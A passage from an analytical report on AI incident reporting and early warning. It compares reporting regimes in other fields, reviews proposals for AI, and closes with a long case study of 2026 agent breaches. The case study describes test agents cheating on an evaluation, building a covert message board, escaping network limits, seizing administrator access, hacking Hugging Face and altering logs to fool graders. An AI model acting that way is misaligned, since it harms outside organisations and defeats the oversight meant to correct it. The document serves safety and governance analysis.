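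Such scores are useful for early warning because they make different kinds of events comparable. Ten events that each had a one in 1,000 chance of causing core damage add up to 0.01 expected accidents, the same as one event with a one in 100 chance. A regulator can therefore look for a trend without waiting for an accident.

The calculation requires an agreed model of how accidents unfold, including the possible sequences of events and a failure rate for each safeguard. No such model exists for AI. Bollinger and colleagues repeat an earlier observation that reactors rest on well-established theory, whereas nobody has a comprehensive theory of how AI systems work. Suppose an agent has escaped its test environment and three safeguards remain. If experts can say only that each has between a 1% and a 30% chance of failing, the probability that all three fail lies between one in a million and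 2.7%, even if they fail independently. The same event could therefore barely qualify as a precursor or be an extremely serious one. The safeguards are also unlikely to fail independently, because an agent that has deceived one monitor is more likely to deceive the next.

METR's catalogue of agent incidents ranks cases by how much oversight it would have taken to catch the agent, but it doesn't assign them probabilities. Unlike reactor operators, developers can sometimes restore the conditions before a near miss and run the agent again. If the agent goes on to do something worse in 30 of 1,000 reruns, they can estimate the probability of that behaviour at roughly 3%. This estimate would leave out how outsiders would have responded, and it would be too low if the agent recognised the simulation and behaved better.

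### Reporting a first case and adding up small ones

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations don't require a calculation for the most feared diseases. A country must notify the WHO of even one case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza, within 24 hours of assessing it. For other events, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
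2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

Two "yes" answers are enough to require notification, so an unlisted disease can still qualify. An equivalent rule for AI could list a few events that developers must report from the first case, such as the theft of a leading model's weights, and use questions to assess the rest. An agent that copied itself to an outside server might qualify as unusual and able to spread, even if it had harmed no one.

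Governments may keep quiet about an outbreak because the news would hurt travel and trade. The regulations therefore allow the WHO to use reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice from Wuhan's health authority about cases of pneumonia, and the WHO then asked China for information. An AI authority with the same power could ask a developer about a cluster of users' posts without waiting for the developer to file a report.

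The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers series of incidents that are each too small to report. Its detailed rules require financial firms to treat repeated computer incidents as one major incident if at least two occur within six months, they have the same apparent root cause, and together they meet the criteria for a major incident. Most firms have to check for such groups every month. For a failure of a critical service, two of the criteria are more than two hours of downtime and costs above €100,000. Suppose a bank's payment system fails twice in six months because of one faulty update, with 90 minutes of downtime and €60,000 in costs each time. Neither failure is major by these measures, but together they come to three hours and €120,000, so the bank has to report them.

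DORA requires each firm to add up its own incidents. A similar rule would help with near misses spread across several cities that use the same emergency-call software only if it applied to the software's provider and the cities reported the near misses to that provider.

### Why some systems get reports and others don't

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Few of the systems try both to learn from mistakes and to punish them. People who fear a fine won't willingly describe a mistake to the agency that could fine them, so a country that wants both learning and accountability may need a separate system for each. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so it can promise confidentiality more credibly than the FAA. Regulators may also be reluctant to seek out reports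 that could make them look bad.

The aviation design has not worked everywhere. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system for rail, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 US railroad companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Airlines and the FAA had helped shape the aviation system from early on, which gave them a stake in it.

A legal duty can produce reports that companies wouldn't file voluntarily. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database come from medical device manufacturers, which file them because the law requires it. Companies also exploit gaps in such laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their reporting rules, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the gap saw 13.1% fewer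 consumer complaints about data breaches. AI companies have similar room to decide what counts as an incident. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed its agents' activity on a German wiki partly because the activity did not amount to a security incident.

Widening the definition risks overloading the people who read the reports. Bollinger and colleagues propose that AI should sort the reports and people should judge the ones it flags. Suppose an office receives 50,000 reports a year and its software passes on 1,000. Staff check the software by reading a random 500 of the 49,000 rejected reports, and they find nothing serious. At 95% confidence, up to 0.6% of the rejected reports, or nearly 300, could still be serious. The office would need to read several thousand rejected reports to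 be confident that it was missing only a few dozen.

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model suits AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details that investigators would need. Labour unions help run another of the FAA's voluntary programmes but barely exist in the AI industry. Harms from general-purpose AI also occur in many industries, so no single group of professionals sees them all. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to classify or investigate AI incidents. Confidentiality would also be weaker. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an anonymous report about an unusual training method could still identify its source.

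Legal exposure also discourages reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports could not be used in lawsuits. Without that protection, a company may avoid recording incidents, which makes it harder for the company to learn from them. But granting immunity to a company whose product has injured thousands of people is a larger concession than granting it to a pilot who made an honest mistake. A workable compromise would keep the report out of lawsuits while leaving victims free to sue on other evidence.

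Companies will also report less if the reports count against them. A regulator could penalise developers for incidents that outsiders find and the developers did not report, rather than rank them by their number of near misses. The overlap between two lists, as in the example above, would give a rough measure of how much each developer misses or withholds.

### Five proposals for AI

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts a practice from software security, in which people who find a flaw privately tell those who can fix it before it becomes public. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the companies building the most advanced models report regularly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wants mandatory, voluntary and public reporting to coexist. Bollinger and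 colleagues propose an international body to watch for AI systems operating outside human control.

*Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), the newest of the five proposals, calls for a federal AI risks council that would meet weekly. The essay has no byline, but its author led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025, so it is probably by Jen Easterly.

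| Proposal | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Developers and others who discover a capability | Evidence of capabilities that could threaten public safety or national security | A coordinator with government backing | Agencies and others able to defend against the threat |
| Kolt and colleagues | Developers of advanced models | Capabilities, test results, safeguards, incidents and near misses | Government, with part of the information going to other developers and independent experts | Government and developers, each choosing their own response |
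| CSET | Companies under a legal duty; anyone else by choice | Incidents | An independent body, such as a government agency | An investigation agency, which finds causes and recommends changes |
| Bollinger and colleagues | Governments, safety institutes, researchers and members of the public | Signs that a system is exceeding what its operators authorised | An international monitoring body | Nobody in particular; the body shares its findings |
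| Weekly council, in the Oman Observer | AI companies and security officials | Incidents, near misses and new capabilities | The council | One senior White House official |

O'Brien and colleagues' process gives the most lead time because it can start before anything has gone wrong. If a developer found that an unreleased model could break into the control systems of water plants, the coordinator could alert the people who protect those plants before the model's release.

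Kolt and colleagues address the obvious objection to sharing such findings, commercial secrecy, by limiting who receives which information. Only the government would receive details of training and of models in development. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports themselves. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that these categories overlap, since a new safety technique may also reveal how a company makes its models more capable. Exchanging reports is also least attractive to developers that have many embarrassing incidents or think they have little to learn from rivals, and their reports may be the most valuable.

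CSET argues for several reporting channels partly because voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. Under its framework, one federal authority would set minimum requirements that other agencies could adapt. Without such coordination in cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another, according to Wei and Heim.

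Reports from the public are especially important for open models, because anyone can run them on their own computers, where the developer can't see what happens. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A reporting system that relies on the largest companies would probably miss such an attack until the victims noticed.

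Bollinger and colleagues propose an international body that would treat small, contained failures as evidence and leave emergency response to others. Because it would be independent of governments, it could examine systems in any country, but it could not demand private data or make anyone act. It would cost about $50 million over its first two or three years, and philanthropists with no ties to the AI companies would pay most of that. Bollinger and colleagues warn that the body could come to share its donors' assumptions about which risks matter, so they want to limit how much any one donor can give.

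The weekly council is the only proposal of the five that makes one named person accountable for each warning. Its members would identify the most dangerous plausible explanation of the week's signals and consider what the government should do if it is true. They would write a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, gaps in what they know, and steps to reduce the risk. A White House official could order more tests, call an emergency meeting or take the matter to the president. The essay argues that the council needs no new law or agency, and cites a CISA programme in which competing technology companies shared information about cyber threats.

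A group that looks for the most dangerous plausible explanation every week will always find one, so it could easily raise false alarms. Suppose the council wrongly raises an alarm in 5% of quiet weeks, and a real crisis develops once every five years. It would raise about 13 false alarms for each real crisis, and officials might stop listening before the crisis came. Writing down the evidence against each scenario would help, as would using most alarms only to order more tests. The council could also give each scenario a probability and have someone outside it check later how often the scenarios came true. That person would need security clearance because the assessments would be classified.

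### What exists in late 2026

Parts of these proposals now exist in the United States. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced in October that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

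CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes the force as a group of advisers, so its announcement probably creates no legal duty by itself. On 12 November, Michael told its members about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. They also discussed how critical infrastructure operators, such as banks and energy companies, could report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats is due to expire in December.

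Like the proposed weekly council, the task force brings incidents to the White House, but it does not include CISA, which ran the programme that the council's proposer wants to build on. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who think CISA's absence could make it harder to work with infrastructure operators.

The closest equivalent to O'Brien and colleagues' coordinator is a clearinghouse led by the Treasury. An executive order of 2 June set it up to coordinate finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*. The order also asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of pre-release access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Both measures concern cybersecurity, so a developer that discovered a dangerous biological capability would need another channel to report it.

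CSET's investigation agency remains a proposal, though DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that members of Congress from both parties want to create a board for cyber and AI incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that existing rules do not reliably lead to independent investigations, even when a company has reported an incident to the authorities.

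OpenAI started its own scheme in September. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* says any employee can flag a case of a model acting against its instructions or safety limits, and staff then decide whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, but more complex cases have no deadline. Varghese says in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that OpenAI would have classed its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face as one of these complex cases, so the most serious warnings could be the slowest to appear. OpenAI cautions, as NASA does, that its reports don't show how often such behaviour happens. OpenAI also decides which of its own failures to make public, which NASA does not do.

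A fine alone may not persuade a company to report. Suppose reporting an incident would cost it $5 million in lawsuits and lost business. California's maximum fine of $1 million for failing to report would not make reporting the cheaper choice, even if the state always found out. A second organisation that knows about the incident could give the company more reason to report, because the company may then suffer most of the loss whether or not it reports.

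Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes a case of this kind. In October, Trajectory Labs, an AI evaluation firm, gave agents an impossible task, and the agents tried to break into Epoch AI's website to find answers. Nobody was harmed and no regulator required a report, but both organisations published accounts on the same day. Neely attributes their openness to each organisation's certainty that the other would publish. When an agent's actions stay inside one company, no other organisation can apply that pressure.

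## The 2026 agent breaches as a test of early warning

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Signs of trouble had been building up inside OpenAI for two months, but almost nobody outside the company knew about them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) later gave dates for these signs, so we can ask who could have acted on them and when.

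OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had turned off some of the safeguards used in its products. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service. They found ways to use that service as a message board and to get online. They then attacked Hugging Face to look for the test answers. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

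Much of this effort to cheat was unnecessary. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the right answer but believed that the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

### When each event became known

The breach was one of several such events in 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes an early version of Anthropic's Mythos that broke out of an isolated system when a researcher challenged it to, then built a route to the wider internet. It also describes an unreleased OpenAI model that left its test environment and posted to GitHub before OpenAI paused it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that Anthropic's Claude models got into three outside organisations. Anadolu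 Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces those breaches back to April. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI first revealed its agents' message board in a conference talk on 5 August.

| Event | When it happened | When its developer knew | When outsiders knew |
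|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos breaks out of an isolated system | April | At the time, since a researcher had asked it to | By July |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents start a message board | 12 May | Late May, but only one team | 5 August |
| OpenAI's agents get online through the package service | 26 May | Late May, but only one team | By 26 August |
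| Agents linked to OpenAI hijack a German website | May | By September | September, through Reuters |
| Agents gain administrator control of the package service | 26 June | 5 July, after a related alert on 27 June | 6 July (the service's supplier); by 26 August (the public) |
| Another OpenAI model posts to GitHub | Before 20 July | Before 20 July | 20 July |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July (the breach); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
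| Agents gain administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems | 19 July | 19–20 July | By 26 August |

A late public date can mean that the developer was slow to notice an event or slow to disclose it. OpenAI failed to detect its role in the Hugging Face breach for nine days after the first intrusion, then announced it one day after discovering it. In the message board case, one team noticed within about two weeks, but outsiders didn't hear about it for another ten weeks. The public dates for Anthropic's three breaches don't show whether the delay was in detection or disclosure.

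The lack of disclosures from other companies was also poor evidence that they had had no incidents. In July, KQED listed Meta among the developers that had disclosed no such events. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that by late August, Meta had said its models had also hacked real systems during testing.

Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did, but did not know who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether its data was affected. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's network led OpenAI staff to files that the agents had left on an outside service. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies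 compared their evidence and connected the cases within a day.

### Whether California's law required a report

KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. However, deception can also trigger the reporting requirement, and the law exempts only tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

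The other three triggers don't seem to apply. The triggers for stolen weights and loss of control require an injury, and none is known. The breach was an unsupervised cyberattack, so the catastrophic-risk trigger depends on how much damage it did. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a copy of the statute, shows that "property" includes intangible property, so stolen code could count towards the $1 billion threshold. But neither company has disclosed anything that suggests a loss near that size.

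The deception trigger is harder to dismiss because OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide the cheating from the grader.

It is unclear whether fooling an automated grader counts as subverting the developer's "controls or monitoring". OpenAI's technical report says that none of the observed attempts changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately saw, and that there was little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers, but the statute does not clearly require the deception to succeed. The agents also forged administrator credentials, which looks more like subverting a control, if a court would accept the forgery as deception.

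The deception must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and told other organisations to expect deliberate attacks by groups of agents in the near term, which is a reason to report it. But the model that led the attack was a research prototype, and in later tests, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT could reduce such attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

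At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its findings about altered logs. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether this breach was reportable. KQED's conclusion agrees with the state's position, but the wording of the deception trigger could also support the opposite conclusion. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the breach.

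Even if the law had applied, a report on the breach would have been too late to serve as a warning. OpenAI learned of its role on 20 July, so a report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. A useful warning would have had to concern the earlier signs, and whether it arrived in time would have depended on the deadline:

| When OpenAI staff learned of a sign | Report due within 15 days, as in California | Report due within 72 hours, as in New York |
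|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | 10 June | 29 May |
| 27 June | 12 July | 30 June |
| 5 July | 20 July | 8 July |

The attack on Hugging Face's systems began on 11 July. A 15-day deadline would have produced a report before that date only for the May observation, while a 72-hour deadline would have produced reports for all three signs. Lowering the reporting threshold without shortening the deadline would therefore have left the two strongest signs unreported when the attack began.

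State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California still needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

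On 18 November, Newsom published recommendations that include wider incident reporting and a state power to order a model's emergency shutdown. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) also mentions two laws he had already signed, on independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes the November package as recommendations for legislation, so the package does not change what developers must report now.

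### Missed signals and tolerated signals

OpenAI missed some signals, which calls for better detection, and carried on after seeing others, which calls for better rules for responding.

On 8 May, an agent whose task was impossible without internet access tried to get online through the package service and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI seems to have missed both events at the time. In late May, more than six weeks before the breach, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access, but the news did not reach the people who later led the response.

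On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In Ansoff's terms, the signal passed the surveillance filter but not the mentality filter, perhaps because signs of hacking did not seem alarming during a hacking test. The agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before the alert, but responders found evidence of this only on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had crashed the service.

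OpenAI then opened a security incident, blocked the flaw, removed the login details that the agents had shared, and told the service's supplier. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back online the next day. The leaders of the response didn't know about the message board, although their colleagues had found it eight days earlier. They fixed the flaw without learning that the agents were working together to find others.

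This account of who knew what comes mostly from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour, but they agreed not to examine the company's safeguards or how well it had responded. Fortune reports that their investigation covered 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local reports 26 June to 13 July; neither period includes May. CyberScoop (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for further details and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

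### Similar events that led to nothing

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened. Anyone who reads OpenAI's timeline today knows which entries belong together, but the staff on call in June did not. A fairer test of whether the breach was foreseeable has to include similar events that did not lead to a breach.

There were many small events. On 13 May, an agent used a publicly exposed access token, which works like a password, to look for a file on Hugging Face. On 26 May, agents in another experiment found six such tokens and used them to create a repository there. OpenAI found no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the breach. The 44 cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, together with the other cheating METR found in its own tests, add at least 126 more events.

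None of the 126 is known to have led to an attack like the one on Hugging Face. If they were a random sample of such events, the true share that lead to such an attack could still be as high as about 2.4%. They aren't a random sample, but the count suggests that cheating by an agent is, on its own, very weak evidence that a breach is coming.

By 5 July, OpenAI had much stronger evidence. Its agents had got online without permission, shared information across separate tests and taken control of a service they were only supposed to download from. By comparison, some incidents in METR's catalogue came close to what an agent would need to start running without permission, but METR judged that the agents were far from able to keep such an operation going against a determined effort to shut it down. From late May, someone with access to OpenAI's records could have foreseen that its agents might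 attack an outside system, though nobody could have known that they would attack Hugging Face in the second week of July.

OpenAI could have been right to stop the test on 27 June even if a breach was unlikely. If failing to prevent a breach is 50 times as bad as stopping a test unnecessarily, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a breach is above 1/51, or just under 2%. Administrator control on 5 July, or even a message board and movement through the network on 27 June, seems enough to put the chance above that threshold. The main doubt is how many similar alerts staff had rightly dismissed. If there were hundreds, the chance that a given alert would lead to a breach may have been well below 2%.

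Independent reviewers could check this by reading the alerts from a dozen past evaluations, including this one up to 5 July, with names and dates removed. They would say which evaluations they would have stopped, without knowing which one came before the breach. If they chose this one and few others, that would be good evidence that OpenAI's staff should have stopped it.

OpenAI's review found some possible leading indicators. Over one training run that contributed to the prototype, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. An alarm based on the overall rate would have missed this rise. However, OpenAI found the pattern only after using what it had learned from the breach to improve its search methods.

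Another indicator was available in advance. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a previously solved one. OpenAI could have removed the unsolved tasks or more closely monitored the agents working on them.

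### What a shared register would have shown

A register of near misses can contain only what someone has noticed and is willing to report. By early July, OpenAI could have reported the late-May observation, the alert on 27 June and the takeover that responders found on 5 July. Anthropic could have reported the Mythos test, and its three breaches if it already knew about them. METR's catalogue was the closest thing to such a register, and companies had shared only two of its cases in confidence. The Loss of Control Observatory relies on posts by users, so it could not have detected any of OpenAI's signs, which occurred in internal tests.

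Three reports in six weeks about the same package service would have shown a worsening pattern. The main benefit might have come inside OpenAI, since whoever filed the third report would have had a reason to look up the first two. The leaders of the response would then have learned about the message board before they restarted the tests. Other developers could have checked whether their own agents were misusing similar services.

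The register would probably not have identified Hugging Face as the target. The tokens that agents used in May were a clue, but the team that noticed the forbidden internet access may not have known about them. If OpenAI had warned Hugging Face about exposed tokens, Hugging Face could have searched its site for more. On 10 July, an agent found 14 tokens in a public dataset on the site and shared them with the other agents, which then used some of the tokens in the attack.

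After the breach, a shared register could have saved several days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. If it had filed the server name and stolen credentials in the register that day, OpenAI could have recognised them by 17 July, when it made contact. Instead, the agents kept working until 19 July, when they gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems and, as Axios reports, read 956 stored secrets.

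### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began stopping the hacking test on 19 July and had blocked it completely by the next day. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the prototype. It has since restricted network access for its research systems. It is also extending its AI monitors, which read a model's step-by-step reasoning as well as its actions, and aims to cover every model that has access to tools.

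The most important change for early warning is in what happens after an alert. For the most severe alerts, the monitoring system pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would not be a sufficient reason under the new rule. OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must report to more senior people, including unauthorised coordination between agents in separate tests.

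OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Catching a known incident is an easy test, because the company has already studied what to look for. The claim also comes without a false-alarm rate. If the monitors paged staff about one harmless run in 100,000, and OpenAI carried out a million runs a week, staff would get about ten false alarms a week. After clearing hundreds of these, they might begin to clear alerts without much thought, and the new rule would then work no better than the old one. OpenAI could let outsiders check for this by publishing how many alerts its staff receive and how often they pause the work.
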